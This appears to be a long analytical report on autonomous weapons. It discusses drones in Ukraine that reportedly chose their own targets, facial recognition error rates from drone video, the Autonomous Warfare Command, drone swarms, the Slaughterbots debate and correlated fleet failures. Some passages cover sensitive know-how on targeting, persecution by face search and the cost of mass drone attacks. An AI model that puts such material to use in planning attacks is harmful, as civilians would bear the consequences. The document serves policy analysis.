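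Whether it was an autonomous weapon depends partly on how large an area its operators chose. A single petrol station leaves the software far less choice than the wide area Israel's Harpy searches for radars. The September text doesn't specify how small an area must be for choosing it to count as choosing the target.

More cases may follow. Ukraine says that Russia has tested these drones around Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that no one has reported deaths from those tests. Fedorov's statement is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position, which Small Wars Journal summarises as fielding no such weapons and prohibiting AI in the final stage of an interception. The claim about fielding may still be true, because Ukraine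 could be testing these weapons without fielding them. But a literal ban on AI in the final stage would forbid the terminal guidance that Ukrainian units use openly, so the rule is probably narrower than that summary.

Outsiders may struggle to confirm later cases. According to Small Wars Journal, a drone with no data link leaves no video feed or operator's log, which makes an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny. The investigators at Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some of the drones failed to explode and that nobody had encrypted the computer. An army that wanted to hide what its drones were doing could easily encrypt it.

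### Piloted drones and the deaths in Sudan

In November 2026, four months after the Zaporizhzhia strike, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that humans "remain, albeit very remotely, in control for now". That is right about almost all drone warfare, but by then it was no longer true of every drone. Public reports describe perhaps a few dozen drones that appear to have chosen their own targets, compared with the vast numbers that pilots have flown.

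The same report cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. This appalling figure is not evidence about autonomy, because NPR counts those deaths among killings by "semi-autonomous" drones, and in US policy that word means an operator picked the target. The figure is also a share of deaths, so it could rise because drones killed more people or because guns and artillery killed fewer.

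If remotely piloted drones can cause most of the civilian deaths in a war like Sudan's, cheap drones are an acute danger with or without onboard targeting. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have saved the civilians these drones killed. Anyone who cites Sudan in support of such a ban has to show that autonomous drones would be worse, for example because they need no pilot or make mistakes that a pilot would not.

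### Where onboard recognition fails

Some of the strangest mistakes happen in scenes that the training images did not cover. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a group of US Marines who spent several days helping engineers train a camera system to detect people. The engineers then challenged eight of the Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight did. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned what people look like when they walk, so it missed them. Newer models are much better, and soldiers under fire have less time for such tricks, but developers still cannot photograph every situation in advance. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a related problem. It may have recognised propane tanks well but had no good way of dealing with the building in front of them.

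Bad weather gives the software poorer images and less time to act on them. A Kargu-2 at full speed covers 20 metres a second. If fog cuts the useful range of its camera to 100 metres, the software has five seconds to find a target, classify it and steer. A thermal camera can detect a warm body in the dark, but it doesn't show which side a person is on.

Decoys fool human pilots too, and both armies in Ukraine put out wooden or inflatable copies of valuable equipment. A decoy that fools the recognition software is also what Bruce Schneier calls a class break, because every drone running that software will keep attacking decoys like it until someone changes the program. Attacks on decoys are harmless to civilians, but a drone may also attack an ordinary object that resembles a target, which is dangerous to them. How often that happens depends on both where the drone is searching and how good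 the software is.

Suppose the software recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military ones. Near the front line, 190 of the 200 trucks in the search area might be military. The drones would then attack about 180 military trucks and, on average, half a civilian one. In a town behind the lines, where only 10 of the 200 trucks were military, they would attack an average of 9.5 military trucks and 9.5 civilian ones, so half of the attacks would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but for any given error rates, the share of attacks that are mistakes rises with the share of trucks that are civilian. A maker could therefore truthfully report good results from the front for a weapon that would be indiscriminate in a town.

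People who are surrendering or wounded pose a harder problem. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on anyone who clearly intends to surrender or is defenceless because of wounds, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Russian soldiers have surrendered to piloted Ukrainian drones by raising their hands and following the drone to Ukrainian lines, which works because an operator is watching the video. Kokhanovskyy's ten drones flew without anyone watching their video, and by his own description they would have killed a man with his hands up.

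Developers could train software to recognise raised hands, but they would find it much harder to make it tell a man lying wounded from a man lying down to shoot. Software that attacks too readily kills people whom the law protects, but if it holds fire too often, enemy soldiers will learn that lying still keeps them safe, and commanders will want it set to attack more readily.

Current technology is therefore good enough for an attacker who does not much care who dies, and for an army that searches only where everyone present is a legitimate target, but not for an army trying to spare civilians in a town. The third premise is only about the first kind of attacker, so it still holds, although the evidence so far comes from a few drones rather than attacks on the scale that Stuart Russell fears.

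### What armed forces are organising for

Armed forces are preparing to use autonomous weapons in far larger numbers. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Klare recounts that it was meant to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. The US Air Force was also developing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed plane that would fly risky missions alongside crewed fighters under the supervision of human commanders. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported finding the type of computer used at Zaporizhzhia in a new Russian cruise missile, though the computer alone does not show that the missile chooses targets.

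The most ambitious reorganisation is the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command. Accounts of when it began differ because they refer to different events. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) described it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026), published the same day, gave late 2027 as the command's start date.

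According to a 30 November memo described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, officials have approved the command's mission and set a firmer deadline of 1 October 2027 for it to begin initial operations. They plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. As of December 2026, the command has a mission and a planning team but is not yet operating. It also needs authorisation from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not legislate.

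The plan for the Autonomous Warfare Command requires less autonomy than the name suggests. According to Vincent, the aim is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and to build large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities", a phrase that also covers remotely piloted drones. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The plan neither commits the United States to buying drones that choose whom to attack nor rules them out. The Pentagon's existing directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Small Wars Journal complains that the directive leaves unclear what counts as appropriate when an enemy is jamming the link, which is when a commander would most want the drone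 to continue without an operator.

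## Facial recognition as a way to choose whom to attack

The drones that reportedly chose their own targets in the war in Ukraine attacked whatever they found in an area, or searched for objects such as propane tanks. According to premise 5, attackers can also pick out people by identity or appearance. Facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces, is the obvious way to identify them. It works very well on people who stand in front of a border camera, but a drone rarely gets a picture that good.

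### How software compares faces

The software first finds a face in the image, much as a drone's software finds a truck, then rotates and scales it to put the eyes and mouth in standard positions. A model converts the adjusted image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template. The numbers don't correspond to features a person could name, such as the width of a nose. Developers train the model on millions of photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people do not.

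The software compares two faces by scoring how similar their templates are, and it reports a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the most widely used public tests of this software. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), each developer uses its own scale for the scores.

A phone that unlocks for its owner makes one comparison to confirm a claimed identity. A police camera compares each passer-by with everyone on a list. In either case the software can miss someone it should recognise or mistake one person for another (a false match). Searching a list is harder because every name adds another chance of a false match.

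Suppose facial recognition software has a probability p of wrongly matching two different people in one comparison, and a target list has N people on it. The chance that a passer-by who is not on the list matches at least one person on it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when N × p is small. NIST (2022) gives a fuller version in which p differs between groups of people. If p is 3 in 100,000, the passer-by has a 0.003% chance of matching a list of one name and about a 26% chance with a list of 10,000. The formula does not fit some software, because that software does more than repeat the same comparison for each name.

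As with distinguishing lorries from rocket launchers, lowering the threshold for a match means the software misses fewer of the people it is looking for but makes more false matches. Both errors occur because photographs of one person vary with age, light and expression, and some strangers look alike. Only better software or better pictures can reduce both at once.

### From border photographs to drone video

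Errors are now rare when the photographs are good. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people in a NIST list search, with one false match per 1,000 searches. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in February 2023 the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a mugshot test with 12 million faces. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had ranked first in searches of a list that size and had cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40% in a year, but it gave no absolute error rates.

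Cameras get worse pictures of people who are walking. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) compared the best software of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The miss rate fell from 35% to 5% on a concourse and from 62% to 20% in news footage, where people often face away from the camera. The table shows their 2024 results beside NIST's results for long-range and drone video, which Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*.

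| Setting | People on the list | False matches allowed | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate, one webcam | 48,000 | 1 in the whole test | Under 0.5% |
| Concourse, professional cameras | 48,000 | 10 in the whole test | 5% |
| News footage | 935 | 100 in the whole test | 20% |
| Long-range, raised and drone cameras, best system | About 560 | 1 in 100 searches | 32% |
| The same video, two commercial systems | About 560 | 1 in 100 searches | 53% and 66% |

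The last two rows come from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. It filmed volunteers from up to 1,000 metres away, sometimes from drones as high as 400 metres. Liu and colleagues' FarSight, the best system in the table, did worse in their own test, which had a longer list and less tidy stored pictures. Using faces alone, and again allowing false matches in 1% of searches, it missed 57% of people whose faces were visible and 82.5% of those whose faces were covered, too small or otherwise unusable.

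Distance makes faces harder to recognise mainly because it leaves too few pixels on the face. Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026), in *GaitFace*, filmed 70 volunteers who stopped 100 metres away and faced the camera. Through a zoom lens, each face was about 210 pixels wide, and four recognition programs missed 0.4% to 2.5% of them, with thresholds meant to allow false matches in 0.1% to 1% of comparisons. On a second camera without the zoom, a face was 18 pixels wide, with about four pixels between the pupils. When the threshold was set so that misses and false matches were equally common, both rates were 37% to 44%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both cameras were on the same third floor, so height cannot explain the difference.

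A camera looking down at a steeper angle captures more hair and forehead than face. Movement blurs the picture, and over long distances warm air distorts it. Liu and colleagues tried to repair distorted video before recognition, but in one test this lowered the miss rate only from 52.4% to 49.9%. Blur and low resolution can also cause more false matches, which matter more than misses when the system is on a weapon.

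Adding body shape and gait cut FarSight's misses from 57% to 45%. But the system had indoor video of each volunteer for comparison, which few attackers would have of the people they wanted to kill. Liu, in *Biometric Recognition*, shows that the right person appeared among the system's top 20 candidates 63% of the time in December 2022 and 83% in August 2024. That would be useful to an analyst who can look through 20 faces, but a weapon has to select one person.

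*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes identifying people from the air as very challenging "even for humans", so a human pilot is also an imperfect benchmark. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* concludes that the technology "still suffers greatly" at extreme distances and from drones. Given these results, a drone probably could not reliably pick one face out of a crowd from high above, but it might still recognise someone from close by, in daylight, when the person happens to look towards it.

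### Ten thousand people and one target

When facial recognition software scans many people to find one, most of its alarms can be wrong even if its error rate is low. Suppose a drone scans 10,000 people, one of them is the target, and the software misses the target 10% of the time. If it falsely matches one innocent person in 1,000, it flags about 10 innocent people, so over 90% of its alarms are wrong. If it falsely matches one in 100,000, it flags 0.1 innocent people on average, and about 10% of its alarms are wrong.

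Small attack drones usually destroy themselves when they strike, so a drone that attacked its first match might hit a lookalike and never reach the target. With 10 false matches scattered at random through the crowd, the drone would hit the right person about 9% of the time.

In a year, more than three million faces passed police cameras on London's streets and the software gave 12 false alerts, or about one in 250,000, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The police watchlist had about 16,800 people on it in January 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). At one deployment in Ilford that month, the cameras saw about 18,000 faces and the software gave 12 alerts, all of them correct. Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognised, so the next table assumes a miss rate of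 10% for London. It applies each set of rates to a crowd of 10,000 that contains one target.

| Rates | False matches | Misses | Innocent people flagged | Alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, looser threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 92% |
| Illustrative, stricter threshold | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% |
| London street cameras | 1 in 250,000 | 10% (assumed) | 0.04 | 4% |
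| Long-range and drone video, best system | 1 in 100 | 32% | 100 | 99% |

The last row overstates the false matches for a weapon sent after one person, because its false match rate comes from searching a list of about 560 people. If false matches rise in proportion to the length of the list, a search for one person at the same threshold would flag about 0.2 innocent people instead of 100, and about a fifth of the alarms would be wrong. A longer list endangers more bystanders, but it also lets the software find more targets.

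The result also depends on whether the target is there. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) describes a trial in which the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces. The group campaigns against the technology, but its figures imply a false match rate slightly lower than the one on London's streets. The only alert was still false, and the cameras found nobody on the list. If an attacker had only a 1% chance of having sent the drone to the right crowd, about 80% of alarms would be wrong even at the London rate.

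In London, trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it, but mistakes still happen. According to South West Londoner, officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, even though he showed them several identity documents. He could still go home and bring a legal challenge. When a drone has onboard targeting, no officer reviews the match, and the person matched has no chance to prove their identity.

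### False matches among different groups

An average false match rate can hide large differences between groups. In one NIST example, the software falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as East European women, and West African women about 19 times as often. In another case the gap was no more than threefold. The testers searched good visa-style photographs against border photographs of about 350,000 people.

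The make-up of that list affects both large ratios. It held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the software more chances to match East Asian women falsely. It held fewer than half as many West African women as East European women, which gave it fewer chances. If people match falsely only within their own group, the false match rate per listed person is roughly 60 times the East European rate for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women. On that assumption, West African women fare almost as badly as East Asian women, which is not obvious from the published ratios.

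These differences persist even with good photographs. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, they can arise when developers train the software on too few faces from one group. Misses depend more on picture quality and increase when a camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin.

BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of ten false alerts in London involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The police called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. The imbalance is hard to interpret without knowing what share of passers-by were Black, which depends on where the police set up their cameras.

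A weapon programmed to attack one man would mostly mistake other men of similar age and ancestry for him. If he lives among people who share his ancestry, a false-match rate averaged across several continents probably understates the danger to his neighbours. His brothers would be at even greater risk.

### A named person, a type of person, or anyone

The software needs a stored photograph and a good view of the face to recognise a named person. It can recognise a type of person, such as a man, an adult or someone in a particular uniform, without either. Clothing or build may be enough, and either may be visible when the face is not. Detecting that a person is present is easier still, and many civilian cameras already do it.

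Stuart Russell warned the House of Lords about weapons that select targets by ethnicity, gender or age. Such weapons would not need to identify individuals, so the poor results of long-range facial recognition do little to rebut his warning. However, appearance is often a poor guide to whether someone belongs to the group an attacker wants to target. Soldiers on opposing sides may wear similar camouflage, and many civilians own some. Software that estimates age will classify some 16-year-olds as adults. People on the two sides of an ethnic conflict often look alike, which is why killers at roadblocks in Rwanda in 1994 checked identity cards.

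The best-known claim that an attack drone can recognise faces comes from Murat Ikinci, chief executive of STM, who has said that the company's Kargu drone has a facial recognition system. The Kargu's camera has a tenfold optical zoom, which gives the claim some plausibility, but a manufacturer's sales pitch is weak evidence of what the drone can do in flight.

No publicly documented attack, including those in Libya, shows a drone using facial recognition to choose its victim. A drone that did so might leave little proof, because investigators would need its software and stored photographs as well as the wreckage.

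### Identity and the right to attack

A correct match establishes only that the person in view is the person in the stored photograph. Whether it is lawful to attack that person depends on facts that a face does not show. International humanitarian law protects civilians unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. A facial recognition system could still correctly match a farmer who carried ammunition for a militia last month but has since gone back to his fields, an officer who is now lying wounded, or a soldier who has since become a medic, although attacking them may now be unlawful.

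The law also requires an attacker to consider everyone else nearby. An enemy commander may be a lawful target at his headquarters, but attacking him at his daughter's wedding would kill too many civilians to be lawful. Outside armed conflict, the stricter rules of human rights law permit police to kill intentionally only when they cannot otherwise protect life, so matching a photograph could almost never be enough to justify killing someone.

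Mistakes in the list itself cause a different problem. If an intelligence officer attaches the wrong photograph to a name, even software that recognises faces perfectly will find the wrong person every time. Someone may also be on the list because of a rumour, or for a reason that no longer applies.

Facial recognition could still make some attacks more careful. It could help staff with the last check before a planned NATO strike, and might stop them from attacking a lookalike. There it is part of a decision-support system and a mismatch gives staff a reason to hold fire, whereas an autonomous weapon treats a match as permission to attack.

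The characterisation of autonomous weapons that states agreed in September 2026 does not clearly cover a drone that searches for one person by face. Personnel who load a named person's photograph have arguably chosen the specific target, which would exclude the drone, even though its software decides which passer-by is that person, the step most likely to go wrong. If the drone is excluded, the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people could fail to apply to it.

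### Massacre, assassination and persecution

An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible does not need facial recognition. Software that detects any human being is enough, and bombs and rifles have long killed crowds without software. Poor facial recognition therefore does not protect a crowd from armed drones. Improving it would not make a massacre much easier, since checking faces would probably slow the attack down.

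Selectivity matters much more for assassination. An assassin with one target and a working radio link can fly the drone and identify the target on a screen, so facial recognition helps most when the link is likely to fail or nobody wants to be at the controls. A government that hopes to deny involvement or avoid starting a war has good reason to worry about hitting the wrong person. A group that wants publicity may not mind such errors, much as Toby Walsh expects terrorists not to mind if their weapons are inaccurate.

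A long list of targets would matter if a government used the drones for persecution. A government that holds identity photographs of its whole population could search for thousands of dissidents, or for members of a minority who look like everyone else. Facial recognition would then replace identity card checks at roadblocks as the way to pick out victims. False matches might even suit such a government, because people who merely resembled someone on the list would also be afraid to go out.

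A government that controls a city can already send police to its opponents' addresses, which is cheaper than using drones and lets it question the people it finds. Drones that recognise faces would be most useful where a government has photographs of its opponents but no police to arrest them, such as in rebel territory or in countries where exiles live.

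## Swarms, and force that needs few people

Premise 4 is that one person can direct force that once required many people. Writers who hold this premise have in mind thousands of drones, which journalists usually call a swarm. Most of the large drone attacks called swarms are not swarms, and an attacker would not need a swarm to kill a crowd.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another. To count as a swarm in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force, drones must change what they do in response to messages from other drones. If one crashes during a search, for example, the rest might divide up its share without an instruction from anyone. Kallenborn calls a group without such messages "drones en masse", which people coordinate either live or by programming the drones in advance.

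Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities are mostly mass launches. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* gives their scale in its title, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the common practice of calling them swarms. A drone that follows a route set before launch flies that route regardless of what happens to the other drones.

In a typical drone light show, a computer works out every drone's path beforehand and checks that no two collide. Each drone then keeps to its own timetable, although the show looks far better coordinated than any weapon. Kallenborn still counts the thousand drones that drew the Olympic rings in 2018 as a swarm. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he uses Intel's shows, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, as evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge. The shows prove that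 one team can keep 2,000 drones in the air, which is relevant to a mass launch, but they are poor evidence that so many drones could react together to an unplanned event.

Swarms can coordinate centrally or in a distributed way. In a central system, every drone reports to one computer, which makes a plan and sends each drone its task. The computer can plan well because it has all the information, but coordination ends if it or its links fail. In a distributed system, each drone runs the same rules and exchanges messages with others. One common method works like an auction, in which each drone broadcasts its distance from a task and the nearest takes it. Klare quotes a 2014 report in which Paul Scharre imagined drones that would "vote" on how to attack, with software that imitated ants, bees and wolves.

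Kallenborn thinks the main limit on a swarm's size is the amount of information the drones have to exchange. A swarm of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 drones have 45 pairs and 1,000 drones have 499,500. Designers can let each drone exchange messages with only a few neighbours, but information then takes longer to cross the swarm, and drones at opposite ends may act on different information.

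Swarming is also hard to combine with onboard targeting. Armies want drones that choose their own targets largely because jamming cuts radio links, yet most swarms need radio to coordinate. The ten drones in Alexander Kokhanovskyy's reported test and the group at Zaporizhzhia attacked without radio, so neither group appears to have been a swarm. The drones in each group seem to have flown at the same time but attacked separately.

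### Trials and combat by late 2026

The table lists how many drones flew together and how many people directed them. Kallenborn gives the figure for the 2017 test. The European figure comes from a report in The Times that Vesti, a Russian state outlet, summarised in August 2026. The Wall Street Journal described the Ukrainian attacks in September 2025. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes the demonstration by the American company Auterion.

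| Setting | Drones | People directing them | What people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US test announced in January 2017 | 103, unarmed | Not given | The mission |
| Ukrainian attacks reported in 2025 | Usually 3, sometimes up to 8 | 3 | The target |
| Tests by at least six European companies | 18 | 1 | Not given |
| Auterion demonstration on a Maryland farm, 2026 | 5 | 1 | Each drone's aim point |

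In the Auterion demonstration, the operator looked at video from the lead drone, marked five points on an old British tank and pressed a button. The five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, all under terminal guidance at once, and hit the tank with chalk instead of explosives.

The American company Shield AI gave the software more to do in a test in Oklahoma. According to InternetUA, two types of drone flew together, one relaying messages to the other. The operators loaded only a general plan, and the software changed routes and reassigned targets in flight without human intervention. Reassigning targets from a list is still different from finding new ones, and the company itself announced the result.

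Vesti also reports that US contractors have demonstrated networks of more than 100 drones and that the Pentagon is working on a concept with up to 500. The largest reported number of drones in an American demonstration has therefore barely risen since 2017. Today's drones can probably do much more than those 103 could, but these numbers are not evidence that swarms are quickly growing towards the thousands that Stuart Russell fears.

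In war, the numbers are smaller still. The Ukrainian unit in the Wall Street Journal's account used a planner, a drone operator and a navigator for a typical group of three drones. That is one person per drone, though the same mission would otherwise have needed nine people. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) correctly says that Ukraine already uses swarm systems, but nothing public suggests that it has sent hundreds of coordinated drones into an attack.

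Carrying supplies may be the more advanced use. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes software that plans routes for a group of cargo drones and keeps them from colliding. One operator marks an area on a map, switches between the drones with a click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry says the system helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month.

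The Pentagon wants similar software for combat units. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes a programme to let one person direct different kinds of uncrewed vehicle. An official involved says it puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". It is a separate problem how much one person can supervise. For premise 4, the evidence so far supports one person directing five to 18 drones in a trial, and perhaps more.

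### *Slaughterbots* and the argument about scale

Russell's argument doesn't depend on coordination. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) likewise argues that autonomous weapons are strategically important because they are scalable, meaning that an attacker can increase their effect just by having more of them. A million rifles also do more harm than one, but firing them takes roughly a million people.

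The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, dramatised this idea with Russell in the film *Slaughterbots*, which they showed at a CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In it, an executive presents tiny drones that recognise faces and tells his audience that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city, "the bad half". Unknown attackers then use the drones to kill politicians and hundreds of students. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to Kallenborn.

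Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, praises the film for replacing Hollywood's conscious, evil machine with ordinary software that people have programmed to kill. This is a useful correction, since the film's drones have no aims of their own and all the malice comes from their users.

In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (December 2017), Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018): that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and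 that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful", and said that chicken wire could stop the drones in the film.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 that they still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They thought the history of arms control counted against Scharre's claim that a ban would fail, and they called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. Weber quotes their complaint that defence officials had dismissed the danger because their experts did not believe in "the Skynet thing", the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. People could use the weapons for mass killing even if no machine ever rebelled.

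In a final response that February, Scharre declined to argue further and tried to explain the disagreement. He wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react to it (CNAS, 2018). In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he also conceded that several non-state groups had launched saturation attacks with drones in the previous few weeks.

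The two sides agreed more than their titles suggest. Scharre had written in his first article that nothing could keep crude autonomous drones out of terrorists' hands, so he accepted that small attacks were possible. He doubted that anyone would build the weapons by the million and then lose control of them. Nearly nine years later, no government is publicly known to have built small drones for killing civilians en masse. But Russia and Ukraine have built the factories for something similar, which makes mass production look less fanciful than it did in 2017.

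The film's price is much too low on present figures. Choussat (2026), an essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, puts the price of a small attack drone at about $500 and the share of drones that never reach their targets at three quarters. $25 million would therefore buy 50,000 drones, and 12,500 would arrive. If each killed one person, the death toll would be 2.5% of the half a city that the executive promises, assuming a city of one million. It would still be several times the toll of any terrorist attack so far.

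### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn argues that one kind of drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction, the armed, fully autonomous swarm, which moves and picks targets without human control. The label matters in law because treaties already prohibit weapons of mass destruction on the seabed and in orbit without defining the term. It may also affect whether governments intervene in a war. The US government alone has used 20 definitions, so Kallenborn instead asks why people treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a separate class, and finds three reasons.

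The first test for a weapon of mass destruction is how much harm it can do. Kallenborn argues that a large enough swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties, though he accepts that drones are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. The second test is moral, because weapons of mass destruction cannot be confined to military targets. Kallenborn argues that this is also true of a swarm that chooses its own targets with present technology. The third test is whether the weapon kills in an unusual way, through disease, poison or radiation. Swarms fail this test because they carry ordinary weapons.

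By itself, Kallenborn's argument about harm would also make large bomber fleets weapons of mass destruction, and nobody classes them that way. Ten thousand drones with large bombs would certainly cause mass casualties, as he says, but so would ten thousand bomber aircraft. The drones differ in that they might need hardly any people, which his first test does not measure.

The moral test is stronger, but its result depends on where the swarm operates. Kallenborn notes that warships on the open ocean are easier to tell from civilian vessels than soldiers are from farmers. An autonomous swarm that attacked only warships far from shore would hardly belong in the same category as nerve gas. His category therefore describes certain uses better than it describes a type of machine, so it would be difficult to write into a treaty.

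He also doubts that swarms would do everything that weapons of mass destruction do. They would make a poor deterrent, because a threat has to be reliable and many defences against drones exist. Researchers at Bard College counted 537 systems on the market for countering aerial drones, while almost nothing protects a city from a nuclear explosion. He expects states to avoid using swarms for assassinations as well, since a large group of drones is easy to notice and trace. But he thinks swarms could be highly effective against civilians, who have no such defences.

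### Defences, cost and small groups

The best evidence on defence comes from Ukraine, whose forces use radars, other sensors, software, fighter aircraft and interceptors against hundreds of incoming drones and missiles a day. Many still get through, and a city at peace has no comparable defences. The technical director of Zitis, a German government technology agency, told The Times that existing air defences could hardly cope with an attack by 10,000 autonomous drones. This is a judgement about a swarm that does not yet exist.

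Armies may also decide that selective swarms are not worth the money. In RUSI's *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?*, Jack Watling points to the logistics of drones that can identify individuals, communicate with each other and navigate a city. He thinks expense would deter armed forces more than ethics would. Production limits would also slow anyone who wanted very large numbers of these drones.

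His point applies less to an attacker who is willing to kill anyone, so Choussat expects indiscriminate drones to arrive first. He thinks the main buyers would be weaker states that want a deterrent, and perhaps later the armed groups they sponsor. He disagrees with Kallenborn about deterrence because he thinks a government could never protect every part of a city.

In a long debate about the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss risks from AI, some readers objected that a terrorist who wants to kill strangers already has simpler means, such as driving into a crowd. One reader found this reassuring, because people know roughly how often such attacks happen, and drones should add little if they are harder to use. The best reply was that a group with money but few recruits could buy more drones, even though it cannot buy more people willing to die.

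Others thought the engineering would be too hard for a small group. Complex weapons need repeated tests, terrorists have few skilled engineers, and intelligence services are better at catching a large conspiracy than a lone attacker. Kallenborn likewise thought coordination would be particularly hard for groups without state support. He could find no commercial software for a true swarm in 2020, but that barrier has probably fallen since.

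The record of non-state groups supports a moderate view. Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul. In January 2018, rebels sent 13 crude drones against two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all, the rebels claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, and Kallenborn could not confirm either account. These were mass launches or separate attacks on a scale of dozens, and non-state groups have come nowhere near thousands.

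Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, is sceptical about states as well. In *Robot Wars* (2024) he argues that scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do, underestimate how much they depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that swarms will favour the attacker. The first objection has held up fairly well, given how few drones have coordinated in combat, but better software could overturn it more easily than the other two. The second is more durable, because an army that wants to hold ground after a drone attack still needs troops, artillery and supplies, though it matters less for a massacre, where the attacker has no ground to hold.

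### One fault in a thousand drones

Identical weapons can all fail at once, a danger that is hard to see in any one of them. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, each with a 1% chance of attacking someone it should not. If the errors are independent, about 10 drones will make wrongful attacks. Suppose instead that every drone runs the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the day's conditions trigger a fault in all of them. On average, 99 launches out of 100 will then produce no wrongful attacks, and the other will produce 1,000.

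| Wrongful attacks per launch | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Worst 1% of launches | About 18 or more | 1,000 |

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If each of n drones has an error probability p, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ, the variance of the number of errors is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With independent errors, the standard deviation here is about 3. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32, because each drone's errors are correlated with those of 999 others.

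A shared fault is also harder to find before a war. If errors were independent, the first full trial would almost certainly reveal several, but an army could run 100 full trials and still have a 37% chance of never seeing the shared fault. Simulations are cheaper than trials, but developers can only simulate conditions they have thought of, so the army might still believe that its drones never make mistakes.

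Letting the drones check one another reduces only independent errors. If three drones vote on a target and each is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If all three have the same gap in their training, they will make the same mistakes, and the vote is still wrong 1% of the time. Messages between drones can also make errors correlated, since one drone's mistaken report may send the others after the same target.

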